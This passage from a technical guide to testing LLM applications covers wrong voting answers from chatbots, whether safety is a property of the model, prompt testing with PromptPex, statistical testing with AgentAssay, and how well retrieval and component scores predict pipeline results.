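Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises the NPR story, reports that Anthropic objected to the testers doing part of the research through its API, the interface that developers' programs use to call a model. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active there. The testers replied that they had checked Claude's API answers against its web answers and found them comparable.

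Anthropic's objection is plausible in general, because a model can behave differently on the web and through its API. *Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 both ways on 100 sensitive statements. With GPT-4o as the grader, each model withheld or filtered content in 18% of its answers on the web, compared with 9% for Gemini and 13% for GPT-5 through the API. The size of the gap is uncertain, because GPT-4o matched the human graders' judgments of moderation less than half the time, but a separately trained classifier also found more moderation on the web. In 2024, Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* reported that the consumer versions of Meta AI and Gemini gave uninformative stock answers to election questions, while their APIs had given inaccurate ones.

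Web search might correct a wrong date, such as the registration deadlines in Michigan that Claude gave as later than they were, but a filter that blocks sensitive content would not. When Anthropic gave two earlier Claude models more than 600 prompts about the midterms, the models searched the web on 92% and 95% of them. The harness provides the search tool, and developers who use the API decide whether to connect it. An answer about a deadline therefore depends on the model, the search tool and the pages it finds, which can include last year's deadline.

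The testers were right to answer the objection by comparing the two interfaces, but the strength of their evidence depends on how many answers they compared. They would need about 170 independent answers from each interface to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of one in three and one in five.

A developer who builds a voter guide on Claude with a new prompt and a retriever for official notices can't rely on either figure. Proof News' *The Multiple Faces of Claude AI*, also from 2024, noted that Anthropic's commercial terms made developers responsible for evaluating whether the API's outputs were appropriate for their use.

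### Is safety a property of the model?

In their 2024 Normal Tech essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a question about safety by looking at a model alone. The essay is mainly about misuse, and its central example is the phishing email, which tricks the recipient into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email itself may be ordinary. The linked page or attached file makes it malicious, and the model never sees either.

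Suppose someone asks a model to write an email that says "Your refund is ready. Click here to confirm your bank details." A shop might send this to a customer who is owed a refund, and a fraudster might send the same words with a link to a fake bank. If all the requests look alike and one in 1,000 comes from a fraudster, the model can't tell which to refuse, so it will turn away, on average, 999 honest requests for each fraudulent one. A grader who sees only the request and the email can't tell whether writing it was a failure either.

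Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, in tools such as email scanners and lists of malicious addresses. They allow exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They also say their argument applies less strongly to failures other than misuse, such as bias and accidents.

The argument depends on how much of the context the model is given. An agent that writes the email and also builds the fake bank page has access to both, so testers could fairly expect it to refuse. But fraudsters can divide the work among separate conversations that each look innocent. A model's refusals in a test that includes the whole scheme would then be weak evidence of how it behaves when given only a fragment.

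Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures make sense for the model and others for the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. If a request is always harmful, a developer can train the model once to refuse it, for every application that uses the model.

A broader form of this reply is that a model brings its knowledge and general dispositions to every application. There is good evidence that this is true of ability. In ShellBench, GPT-6 Luna passed at most 21.3% of attempts in any harness, while each of the top four models passed at least 53.2%. Rasheed and colleagues found that accuracy fell from about 90% on two sets of questions to 44% on school mathematics problems. The drop occurred in every type of framework, and they attribute it to the underlying model. However, the frameworks also shared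 prompts and grading, so a fault in either could have contributed.

A model's habits also carry over to applications, but less reliably. In mini-SWE-agent's standard setup, which lets the model decide whether to write tests, GPT-5.2 wrote new test files on 2.4% of problems and Kimi K2 Thinking on 97.6%, so the habit clearly differs between models. Chen and colleagues then gave four models prompts that encouraged or discouraged writing tests. The agents started or stopped writing them as requested on 37% to 93% of problems, depending on the model, but the number of problems each model solved changed by at most 13 out of 500.

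One ShellBench task, choosing a venue for a dinner, shows the same contrast. Agents chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts, but many attempts failed because the agents didn't name the files that supported the choice. With GPT-6.1 Sol, this omission was the only fault in eight of nine attempts in Codex and in one of nine in OpenClaw. On safety, though, Koc and colleagues report that the choice of harness had little effect overall. Their safety criteria cover conduct that would also matter to a shop, such as keeping a private calendar entry out of a reply.

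Narayanan and Kapoor accept that studying models makes sense where people rely too heavily on wrong answers, and they cite a test of election questions. Web search has since weakened that example, because a model with outdated knowledge can now look up the answer. A model that tends to give in to insistent customers would probably do so in any shop, but a firm prompt in the refund assistant could similarly make this rarer, and the $100 rule would limit the cost.

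### What a model score can decide

Model tests are most useful for drawing up a shortlist. The same four models took the top four places in four of ShellBench's five harnesses. In the fifth, Pi, Muse Wonder Full narrowly beat Gemini 4 Carbon to a place in the top four. A team can therefore put some trust in such a shortlist, at least for tasks like ShellBench's, but should choose among the models on it by testing them in its own pipeline. It can also consider price. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 1.1 points less than GPT-6 Astra at about one-sixth of the estimated token cost per attempt. That saving probably matters more than a one-point difference on tasks that aren't the team's own.

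Tests of the model alone can also rule out a model that lacks an ability the application needs. A low score is stronger evidence than a high one. If a model fails to follow a short written policy in several good harnesses, the shop has little reason to expect it to succeed in the shop's own harness, but a model that follows the benchmark's policies may still fail to follow the shop's. Before rejecting a model, the shop should check whether another component could supply the missing ability. For example, a model with weak arithmetic may still be suitable if ordinary code calculates the refund.

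The third use is to share the work of testing. If the shop ran all 12 models on 500 saved requests, three times each, it would need 18,000 runs. If it started from a published shortlist of four, it would need 6,000. Sharing saves the most work on tests that few shops could run themselves, and it is one practical argument for placing some legal duties on model developers and for testing models centrally for dangerous capabilities.

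The shop still has to pay for its own tests and repeat them when the model changes, since an update can break a prompt that worked before. Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating More with Less*, show how to make repeat tests cheaper. They sorted the tasks in SWE-bench Verified into categories, by project and length for example, and took tasks from each in turn. For one agent, 100 of the 500 tasks gave a success rate within 0.8 points of the full result and cut the cost from $225 to $47. When they had a language model pick the tasks that looked hardest, 53.0% revealed failures, compared with 27.4% of a random sample. The shop could use the hard cases to find faults, but it would need the representative sample to estimate how often the assistant fails.

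## Can a prompt be tested as a unit?

Once the shop has chosen a model, it controls the refund assistant largely through prompts. A developer might edit the drafting prompt several times a week, and testing it by itself, like a function, would be convenient, but a prompt is only text and does nothing until a model processes it. *Promptware Engineering* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares the model to a runtime environment, the software that executes a program. But a programming language has a definition that fixes what each line should do, so a developer can usually predict how a program will behave on another machine. English instructions have no such definition, and models differ in how they follow them.

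*PromptPex* (Sharma, de Halleux and colleagues, 2025) describes a prompt that asks for the part of speech of a word in a sentence and says to return only the tag, such as NN for a noun. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss usually did so, but the older GPT-3.5 often wrote "Output:" before the tag, which would break any code that expects a bare tag. Whether this prompt works depends on the model. The smallest unit that can be tested is therefore the prompted call, which includes the model version, settings and context format.

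A developer can still check the prompt's text alone. Ordinary code can confirm that the drafting prompt has a slot for the policy passage and fits within the model's length limit. These checks are easy to run and catch mistakes such as a deleted slot, but they give no evidence about the drafts.

### Changes that void a result

The result of testing a prompted call stops applying when any part of the call changes:

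- **The wording of the prompt.** The effect of even a small edit is hard to predict.
- **The model version.** A provider may update the model behind an unchanged name. Asking for a dated version, where the provider offers one, reduces this risk.
- **The settings.** The most familiar is temperature, which controls how much randomness the model uses in choosing words.
- **The context format.** This includes the order of the retrieved passages, the labels around them, the amount of earlier conversation and the descriptions of any tools.

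The new call may behave exactly like the old one, but the developer has to rerun the tests to find out. A change in what customers ask is less serious, because the shop can recalculate the overall failure rate from a data sheet. A new grader doesn't affect the call, but it makes the old and new pass rates hard to compare.

### Generating tests from the prompt

Writing tests for every prompt by hand is slow. PromptPex, a tool from Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, automates most of the work in six steps:

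1. **Describe the valid inputs.** OpenAI's GPT-5 reads the prompt and lists what an input must contain. For the part-of-speech prompt, it listed a sentence and a single word from that sentence. The prompt never says "single", so a developer who wants to allow "ice cream" learns that the prompt has a gap.
2. **Extract the output rules.** GPT-5 lists rules that every output must satisfy whatever the input, for example that it contains only the tag. The developer can edit both lists.
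3. **Invert the rules.** GPT-5 writes the opposite of each rule, such as "return the tag and its full name".
4. **Write the tests.** For each rule and each inverse, GPT-5 writes valid inputs that might bring out the behaviour described. One inverse rule led to a test on the word "Play", which can be more than one part of speech and so might cause a model to return several tags.
5. **Run the tests** on each model that the developer is considering.
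6. **Grade the outputs.** Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, receives the prompt and the output, and decides whether the output complies with the prompt. It doesn't see the input.

Sharma and colleagues tried PromptPex on 22 prompts and four open models, gpt-oss and three smaller ones. For comparison, they asked GPT-5 to write varied, challenging tests directly from each prompt. PromptPex's tests produced a higher share of non-compliant outputs than GPT-5's on all four models, and the difference was especially clear on gpt-oss, the strongest of them. Tests from inverse rules produced more non-compliance than tests from the original rules on every model. Almost all the generated inputs were valid. The tests also revealed differences between the models, and for some prompts a small model did well enough. For instance, two of the smaller models handled the part-of-speech prompt effectively, so a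 developer could save money by using one of them.

On average, 89% of the extracted rules had a basis in the prompt. To see whether the rules left anything out, the team built a second prompt from a description of the task plus the rules, and compared how often the two prompts produced non-compliant outputs. The average agreement was 96.8%. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it is a cosine similarity, which compares the pattern of the failure rates and ignores their size. If the second prompt had failed exactly twice as often throughout, the agreement would have been 100%.

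The main result also depends on the grader, o4-mini. When it wrongly rejects a good output, the test that produced that output counts as having exposed a failure. The team reduced one source of bias by withholding PromptPex's rules from the grader, so that it judged both sets of tests by the prompt alone. They ran each test only once per model, so some failures may have been due to chance. Because PromptPex targets borderline cases, its failure rates are a poor guide to how often a call will fail in ordinary use.

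### Why a compliant answer can be wrong

Checking only whether an output complies with its prompt can miss wrong answers. Suppose the prompt for the refund assistant's classifier says "Return one label: refund, delivery or other." A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for the money back, and the model returns "delivery". The output complies with the prompt even though the label is wrong, and a classifier that gave that label to every message would score 100% for compliance.

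Conversely, "Output: refund" breaks the rule about returning only the label, but the classification is right, and more tolerant code could still read it.

PromptPex can't catch the wrong label because its rules deliberately leave out how the output should depend on the input, and its grader isn't given the input. For the drafting step, this excludes the most important requirement, that the decision and amount agree with the policy. PromptPex also can't yet generate retrieved documents to go with a test, so it couldn't test the drafting prompt anyway. Sharma and colleagues say that the tool checks compliance and that developers must add the correct outputs themselves. This is easy enough for a classifier, since a person can label a few hundred messages in a day. For a draft, the tester has to check particular facts, such as the amount, or use a grader that is given the message and the policy.

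Compliance tests are still useful where other code reads the output. A malformed label can stop the whole assistant, and a tester can check for malformed labels without knowing the right answer to any message.

### Requirements that the prompt leaves out

A prompt can also fail to state what its author wants. The classifier's prompt has no instruction for a customer who asks for a refund and also wants to know where the replacement is. Sharma and colleagues found a similar gap in a prompt for sorting news articles, which didn't specify whether an article could belong to two categories. A high share of the listed rules generally had a basis in the text, but this prompt was an exception because GPT-5 filled such gaps with rules of its own. These invented rules may be the most useful part of the list for a developer, because they point to decisions that nobody has made.

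In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how models cope with such gaps. Models inferred the omitted requirement in 41.1% of cases, but underspecified prompts were twice as likely to get worse when the model or the prompt changed, and accuracy sometimes fell by more than 20%. So if the classifier currently gives "refund" for mixed messages, as the shop would like, that pass is weaker evidence of how the next model version will behave than a pass on something the prompt requires.

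Yang and colleagues found that writing every requirement into the prompt doesn't consistently help, because models can follow only so many instructions and requirements can conflict. Standard tools for optimising prompts gave little benefit either. Their own method, which takes the requirements into account, improved performance by an average of 4.8% over the alternatives. They recommend that developers look for unstated requirements, then test and monitor them. Developers can leave a requirement out of the prompt and still keep a test for it.

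Wanqin Ma, Chenyang Yang and Christian Kästner argued in their 2024 paper *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* that prompts should be retested after model updates, which can break them. Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025) cite that work in *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* and illustrate the problem with an invented home assistant. When a user says "It's too dark to read", the assistant turns on the lights. After an unannounced update, it sometimes asks whether the user would like the reading lamp on. Both responses are reasonable, and if the prompt doesn't specify whether to act or ask, both comply with it. Only a test that records what the developer wanted would reveal the change.

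### When the same call passes and fails

Setting the temperature to zero makes a call's results vary less from run to run. Hasan and colleagues recommend it for debugging, but they also cite research in which some variation remained. Also, if the shop uses a higher temperature with customers, a test at zero isn't testing the same call that customers get.

The tester therefore still has to compare a pass rate with a threshold, and the comparison can easily mislead when there are few runs. A call that produces acceptable output 80% of the time will pass at least nine of ten runs about 38% of the time.

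Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, proposes a method that allows for this uncertainty. The tester calculates a 95% confidence interval for the true pass rate, using a standard formula known as the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed pass rate, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The verdict is "pass" if the whole interval is at or above the threshold, "fail" if the whole interval is below it, and "inconclusive" otherwise. With a threshold of 85%, a call that passes 90% of its runs gets these verdicts:

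| Runs | Passes | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 78.6% to 95.7% | Inconclusive |
| 100 | 90 | 82.6% to 94.5% | Inconclusive |
| 200 | 180 | 85.1% to 93.4% | Pass |

An ordinary test would have reported a pass after 50 runs. The "inconclusive" verdict means that there is too little evidence, and the developer can then choose to pay for more runs or hold back the release.

There is a catch in simply adding runs until the verdict changes. Each new look at the results is another chance for a lucky pass, so the 95% confidence no longer holds. AgentAssay also offers a sequential test, devised by the statistician Abraham Wald, which allows the tester to look after every run. Suppose the shop wants to distinguish a call that passes 90% of the time from one that passes 80%. It accepts a 5% risk of failing the better call and a 10% risk of passing the worse one. The tester keeps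 a score that starts at zero:

- Each passing run changes the score by ln(0.8/0.9), or −0.118.
- Each failing run changes it by ln(0.2/0.1), or +0.693.
- The verdict is "pass" once the score falls to ln(0.10/0.95), or −2.25.
- The verdict is "fail" once the score rises to ln(0.90/0.05), or +2.89.

A call passes the test after 20 straight passes and fails it after five straight failures, and a single failure cancels about six passes. By Wald's formulas, the test takes about 54 runs on average if the call's true pass rate is 90% or 80%, compared with about 100 for a fixed-size test with the same risks of error. Bhardwaj gives 34 runs for the 80% call, but the paper's own formula gives 54. A call with a true pass rate of 85% takes longest, roughly 80 runs, because its passes and failures nearly cancel out.

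Running a test more times doesn't correct for a faulty grader. If a grading model accepts 95% of good drafts and 20% of bad ones, a call that is right 90% of the time will appear to be right 87.5% of the time. Bhardwaj recommends grading with ordinary code where possible.

What the tester repeats also matters. AgentAssay runs one input many times, which measures how reliably the call handles that message. If a call always handles half of customers' messages correctly and always fails on the other half, 200 runs on one message will give a pass rate of either 0% or 100%. To estimate the failure rate across October's messages, the shop should draw 200 of them at random and run each once. It can then rerun the failures to see which messages fail every time and which fail only sometimes.

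### Checking AgentAssay's claims

AgentAssay's main purpose is to detect regressions, cases where a new version does worse than the old one. This takes more runs than checking one version against a threshold, because both pass rates are uncertain. By Bhardwaj's formula, a tester needs about 215 runs of each version to have a 90% chance of detecting a drop in pass rate from 90% to 80%. With 100 runs of each, the chance is about 64%.

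But the rule for declaring a regression has a flaw. It requires both a statistically significant drop and an observed drop of at least 10 points, the smallest that matters here. If the true drop is exactly 10 points, the observed drop will be smaller about half the time, however many runs the tester makes. The rule would therefore report this regression only about half the time, but according to Bhardwaj's theorem it should do so at least 90% of the time. A tester can fix this by setting the smallest reportable drop well below the drop the test must catch, for example at 5 points.

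The experiments don't settle how well the method works. Bhardwaj ran 7,605 trials with five models on shopping, customer support and coding tasks, for a total of $227. The trials confirm that agents vary a good deal in how much they write and how long they take. But in the experiment that compares AgentAssay's methods, every run passed, so there was no drop in the pass rate to detect. Experiments with deliberately introduced regressions are still in preparation.

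This affects each of the headline results:

- **A 78% saving from sequential testing.** The test stopped after 22 runs every time, compared with a fixed 100. That is what happens when every run passes. A call that sometimes fails would usually need more runs.
- **86% detection by "behavioural fingerprints", compared with 0% for pass rates.** A fingerprint combines measurements of a run, such as the tools used, the number of steps and the cost. Since the pass rate never fell, 0% was the right result for a test of pass rates. The fingerprints picked up other differences, but without a known regression it is impossible to say how many of them mattered or were false alarms. The text also gives the figure as 79% in places.
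- **A 100% saving from the full system.** This comes from analysing stored records of earlier runs. A new version has no earlier runs, and Bhardwaj acknowledges that checking it for regressions requires fresh ones.

The three-way verdict and the sequential test use well-established statistics, so a shop can adopt them without relying on these experiments. Fingerprints might give an early warning if, for example, the drafting step suddenly starts writing replies twice as long, but someone would still have to judge whether the longer replies are worse.

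### What developers test

Few developers seem to test prompts this way. Hasan and colleagues collected about 127,000 test functions from 39 open-source frameworks for building agents and 439 applications built with them. They then classified a sample of 759 by hand according to the part of the agent under test:

| Part under test | Frameworks | Applications |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and other resources, such as parsers and databases | 29.7% | 39.2% |
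| The four most-tested parts together | 65% | 75.6% |
| The model and its planning | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| Prompts | about 1% | about 1% |

According to the study's abstract, over 70% of testing effort goes to tools and workflows. In the detailed results, the share is that high only for applications, and only if it also includes tests of outputs, monitoring, and limits such as guardrails and timeouts. In earlier machine-learning projects, the model received 24% to 30% of the testing. DeepEval, a toolkit that uses a language model as a grader, appeared in 1.1% of the application tests and none of the framework tests.

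The figure for prompts represents only about four tests in each sample, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 2.7%, which is still very low. The sample of applications also has limited variety, because ten projects contain about 70% of all application tests. The team sampled in proportion to size, so those projects should supply about 70% of the sample too.

More seriously, the team counted only Python functions in files with names starting "test_". Many developers keep their prompt tests elsewhere, in configuration files or separate evaluation scripts, and the study would miss those. The number of functions is also a poor measure of effort. A date parser may need 30 small tests that run in a second, while a single prompt test may involve 200 model calls. Some of the imbalance is also sensible, since deterministic code is quick to test and its failures are easy to trace.

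Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) searched more broadly in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps in AI*. They examined documentation, configuration and evaluation scripts as well as tests in 157 popular open-source agent projects as of May 2026. Of these projects, 87.3% had conventional tests and 49.7% had some form of evaluation, benchmark or adversarial testing. This suggests that Hasan and colleagues missed a good deal of testing, but also that about half of these projects have no visible evaluation of how the model behaves. A project counts toward the 49.7% if it contains a single evaluation script, even one that nobody has run for a year, so the share that regularly retests its prompts is probably lower.

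Only eight projects, or 5.1%, had tests for prompt injection (instructions hidden in a web page or document to redirect the model) or similar attacks. Some of these tests don't involve a model. One project's tests, for example, check that the code that assembles a prompt keeps its parts in the right order and rejects suspicious file names. These checks are worthwhile, but they don't show whether the model would obey an instruction hidden in a customer's message.

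Hasan and colleagues suggest that developers avoid testing model behaviour partly because they are used to tests that give the same result every time, and partly because of the cost. For short prompts, running the model is rarely the main cost. Bhardwaj paid $0.0018 per run for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so 200 runs would cost 36 cents. Hasan and colleagues cite a price of nearly $79 per 1,000 evaluations for a top reasoning model, so grading those 200 outputs with one would cost about $16. The refund assistant's classifier is a good place for the shop to start because, once someone has labelled the messages, ordinary code can grade the answers for almost nothing.

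## How closely do component results track pipeline results?

Raising the classifier's accuracy from 94% to 98% helps the shop only if more customers get the right refund. If every such gain improved the final result, the shop could test its steps one at a time, which is cheaper, and seldom run the whole assistant. Most of the evidence on whether this happens concerns retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a retriever finds documents and a model writes an answer from them. The refund assistant works this way when it drafts a decision from the shop's policy.

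### Relevance scores and answer quality

Testers usually label documents as relevant or irrelevant to each question, then check how high a retriever ranks the relevant ones. In the most common score, nDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), each relevant document adds 1/log₂(i + 1) to a total, where i is its position, and the tester divides that total by the highest possible. When only one document is relevant, the score is 1 if it comes first and 0.39 if it comes fifth.

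*Evaluating Retrieval Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Salemi and Zamani, 2024) found these scores a poor guide to answer quality and proposed an alternative called eRAG. The tester gives the model one document at a time, grades each answer against the correct one, and uses the grade as that document's relevance label. The table shows how closely nDCG matched the quality of the final answer under four kinds of label, for passages found by keyword search. The coefficient is Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two measures put every pair of questions in the same order, 0 if they agree on half the pairs, and −1 if they always disagree.

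| Dataset | Benchmark's own labels | Labels from a language model | Passage contains the answer | eRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| TriviaQA | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| HotpotQA | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 0.03 | 0.02 | – | 0.40 |

The benchmark's labels probably tracked pipeline results poorly in part because they apply to whole Wikipedia pages, and the study counted every 100-word passage on a relevant page as relevant. The answering model was also tiny by current standards, with 60 million parameters.

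eRAG's advantage may partly reflect how hard the questions were. Within each column of results, the retriever and the model stayed the same and only the question changed. If a question is so easy that the model answers it whatever it reads, every document gets a high grade and the final answer is also right. The coefficient rises, although the grades contain no information about the retriever. *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (2026) describes a similar puzzle. Several retrieval metrics correlated very strongly with people's ratings of the answers, sometimes more strongly than with whether the retriever had found the right passages. As that paper notes, relevance alone can hardly explain this.

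eRAG came last in a comparison that removed the effect of difficulty. Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, gave a model ten different sets of five passages for each question and checked whether a metric ranked the ten sets correctly. They used five datasets and six models. Averaged over the 30 combinations, the rank correlation with answer quality was 0.54 for nDCG and 0.18 for eRAG. They blame eRAG's neglect of misleading passages, and also its grading by word overlap. The design favoured relevance labels, however. Half of the sets contained no relevant passage, and the study never counted an answer from those sets as correct.

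Misleading passages do real damage. Given one relevant passage and four harmless irrelevant ones, the model Llama 70B answered 90.3% of questions correctly. With four misleading passages instead, it answered 83.5%. Ordinary relevance scores cannot distinguish the two cases. Trappolini and colleagues therefore assign each passage a utility u, the probability that the model attempts an answer after reading only that passage. Utility is positive for relevant passages and negative for irrelevant ones. Their metric, UDCG, combines the utilities of k passages:

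UDCG = σ((Σu⁺ + γΣu⁻) / k)

u⁺ and u⁻ are the positive and negative utilities, γ is a weight set to 1/3, and σ is a function that maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the refund assistant retrieves the damaged-goods policy (u⁺ = 0.9) and four passages about exchanges. If each of those four leads the model to answer 80% of the time, UDCG is 0.49; if each does so only 10% of the time, it is 0.54. Across the 30 combinations, UDCG's average correlation was 0.64, about 18% above nDCG's, although the paper gives the gain as 36%. The share of retrieved passages that are relevant had a correlation of 0.58, which suggests that the order of passages has little effect on a model's answers. UDCG requires the model's output probabilities, which many commercial APIs don't provide.

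Even a set of highly relevant passages can leave out something the customer needs. A customer might ask whether the cracked kettle qualifies for a refund, how long payment takes and who pays the postage. Five passages on eligibility would all be relevant but answer only the first question. In *Beyond Relevance*, Samuel, Yates and colleagues (2026) compared relevance with coverage, a score that credits a retriever for each needed fact and gives less credit for repeats. They tested 15 retrieval set-ups in four pipelines that write reports from news articles on 19 topics. They measured quality as the share of needed facts that the report contained with a proper citation.

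| Pipeline | Relevance, by topic | Coverage, by topic | Coverage, averaged over topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches once | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Searches with three queries | −0.01 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| Searches with ten queries | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| Searches repeatedly to fill gaps | −0.02 | 0.33 | 0.29 |

These are ordinary (Pearson) correlations. In the pipeline that searches once, coverage predicted well which retriever would give the best reports overall, but it predicted the quality of a particular report much less well. The link was weaker where the model wrote its own queries, presumably because a model can make up for a poor retriever by searching again. In the repeated-search pipeline, plain keyword search and one of the strongest retrievers both produced reports with 49.0% of the needed facts. The last column is imprecise because it covers only 15 set-ups. The 0.29 is compatible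 with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.26 to 0.70.

Relevance scores tracked pipeline results more closely on short factual questions, where a single good document is often enough. Using more relevance scores adds little new information. In *Controlled Retrieval-augmented Context Evaluation for Long-form RAG* (2025), several of these scores had a rank correlation (tau) of 0.8 to 0.9 with each other but below 0.6 with answer coverage.

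### Gains that overlap

Teams often try out improvements one at a time and adopt all the ones that help. Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, tested whether the separate gains add up, using 450 configurations of a RAG pipeline. The three changes that helped retrieval most were:

- adding a second model to re-sort the results;
- switching off a filter that penalises similar passages;
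- adding a note about the source document to each passage.

Based on the three components' separate gains, the predicted rise in nDCG was 47%, from 0.41 to about 0.60. A pipeline with all three achieved a 17% rise, to about 0.48. Across 17 combinations, the shortfall ranged from 7% to 72% of the predicted gain, with a median of 41%.

Levy and colleagues suggest that the techniques partly do the same job. For example, if a reranker already moves last year's policy to the bottom of the list, a second technique that does the same adds nothing. However, the combined pipeline differed in other ways, so overlap may not explain the whole shortfall. Elsewhere in the paper, they say that the notes about source documents take effect after retrieval, which is hard to reconcile with the large gain in retrieval from those notes.

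Gains in faithfulness, the extent to which the retrieved documents support the answer, seemed to add up better. Four separate gains predicted a 28% improvement, and the best pipeline achieved 32%, though it may not have used the same four techniques. Levy and colleagues had also set a formal test in advance, which required interactions between pairs of stages to explain at least 20% of the variance in faithfulness, but the interactions explained less than that. The evidence against adding up gains therefore comes mainly from the retrieval results.

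Retrieval quality and faithfulness had almost no correlation across configurations (−0.01). This is plausible because an assistant that retrieves last year's refund policy and follows it exactly gives a faithful but wrong answer. The study measured retrieval on 93 questions and faithfulness on 56 different ones, and with so few questions, chance variation would hide a weak relationship.

### When a better step makes the pipeline worse

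Even if gains overlap, a shop could still work on one step at a time, provided that a better step never made the assistant worse. Mathematicians call such a relationship monotonic. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems*, report that pipelines often behave this way. Their method, LLMSelector, chooses a language model for each step by repeatedly picking one step and giving it the model that performs best there. They prove that this finds the best combination under certain assumptions, including two about the steps:

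- The ranking of models for a step stays the same whichever models the other steps use.
- Switching a step to a better model never lowers the performance of another step.

LLMSelector beat the best single model by 5 to 70 percentage points on six tasks. This success is indirect evidence of monotonicity, which the method assumes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the two conditions don't always hold.

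The shop's new retriever from the earlier example breaks the second condition, because its conflicting passages cut drafting reliability to 92.4%. The assistant still improved, but only because the retriever's misses fell from 10% to 2%. If they had fallen only to 6%, the combined success rate would have dropped from 87.8% to 86.9% (0.94 × 0.924), even though the retriever had improved. The retriever had to reduce its misses to about 4.9% just to keep the combined rate unchanged.

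An extra check can also make results worse. Levy and colleagues found that faithfulness was highest with two of their quality checks switched off. When a check rejected an answer, the pipeline revised the retrieved material and could discard evidence the answer needed. In one case it removed 14 of 15 passages.

Steps can also be too alike. In one of Chen and colleagues' pipelines, three models answer a question and three more debate which answer is right. On one question, GPT-4o filled all three answering roles and gave the same wrong number, 8, each time, so the debaters had no correct answer to choose. With three different models, the answers were 8, 3 and −18, and the debaters correctly chose 3. A team that picked the most accurate model for each role separately could easily end up with the same model in all three answering roles.

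Improving one component can leave the pipeline's score unchanged. Chen and colleagues built a two-step pipeline in which one model finds a task in a long table and another solves it. Every task included the comparison 10.9 > 10.11, which many models at the time got wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always found the task but couldn't solve it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro always solved a correctly extracted task but often extracted the wrong one. Used for both steps, Claude scored 0% and Gemini scored 30%. With Claude finding the tasks and Gemini solving them, the pipeline scored 100%. When the pipeline started with GPT-4o mini in both steps, changing either model alone didn't raise the score, so a team that judged each change by the final score would have kept GPT-4o mini for both.

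Wu, Sarthi and colleagues (2025), in *Optimas*, try to build monotonicity into the component score. They call a component's score r aligned with the pipeline's result R if, for any two outputs y⁺ and y⁻ that the component might give for the same input,

r(y⁺) ≥ r(y⁻) implies E[R | y⁺] ≥ E[R | y⁻]

In words, the output with the higher component score must lead, on average, to a pipeline result at least as good. To learn such a score, Optimas runs the pipeline up to the component, generates two candidate outputs and runs the remaining steps with each. A small model then learns to predict which output leads to the better result. On pairs not used in training, the output with the higher score led to the better result 78% of the time on average, ranging from 65% on medical questions to 91% on code generation.

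Optimas improved all five pipelines in the study, by an average of 12% over the best alternative method. It adopted a change that raised a component score only if the final result also improved on a small set of test cases. It updated the scores after each change because a new component can make the old ones inaccurate. An aligned score also reflects the quirks of the final measure. In one pipeline, the final measure rewarded word overlap with a short reference answer, and the component score came to be higher for brief outputs.

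### Defects where components meet

Component scores can also miss faults in the way components fit together. Shao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Correctly Integrated into Software Systems?*, define an integration failure as one in which each component works according to its own specification but the combination fails. In practice, they counted a failure if developers could reduce it by changing only how the components interact, without retraining the model or patching a library. They examined 100 open-source applications that combined a language model with document retrieval, as of May 2024, and found 546 such defects. In 77% of the applications there were more than three types. Some of the common ones could easily occur in the refund assistant:

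| Defect | Share of applications |
|---|---|
| Letting the prompt exceed the model's length limit | 85% |
| Failing to check the format of the model's input | 83% |
| Giving the model unclear context | 77% |
| Managing the conversation history poorly | 44% |
| Receiving output in a format that other code can't use | 26% |

These figures are a poor guide to how often users encounter failures, because a defect such as a missing length check does no harm until someone uploads a very long document. The study was also designed to find integration defects, so it can't show what share of all defects they make up. *The Foundation Cracks* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers all kinds of bugs, but in two libraries for running models rather than in applications. The most common cause was incorrect use of programming interfaces, which accounted for 32% of 230 bug fixes in one library and 48% of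 83 in the other. The libraries' own tests missed most of the bugs.

Some bugs appear only after the model replies in a certain way. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026), a study of bug reports from four agent projects, calls these bugs agent-reactive. A test with scripted replies will catch one only if someone thought to include the reply that triggers it.

In *From weeks to a day*, Saberidokht writes that Airbnb had checked language detection, preprocessing, the model and the serving code separately. Each looked fine, but the combined system still behaved unexpectedly in production. Saberidokht mentions a detector that misidentified messages in mixed languages, preprocessing that cut off a field the model needed, and delays that depended on what was in a cache.

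The mixed-language error looks like an ordinary component fault, which tests of the detector could have caught if they had included such messages. The cut-off field is a better example of a fault between components, because code that shortens text to a set length may be doing what its developer intended. Saberidokht gives no counts, so we can't tell which kind of fault was more common.

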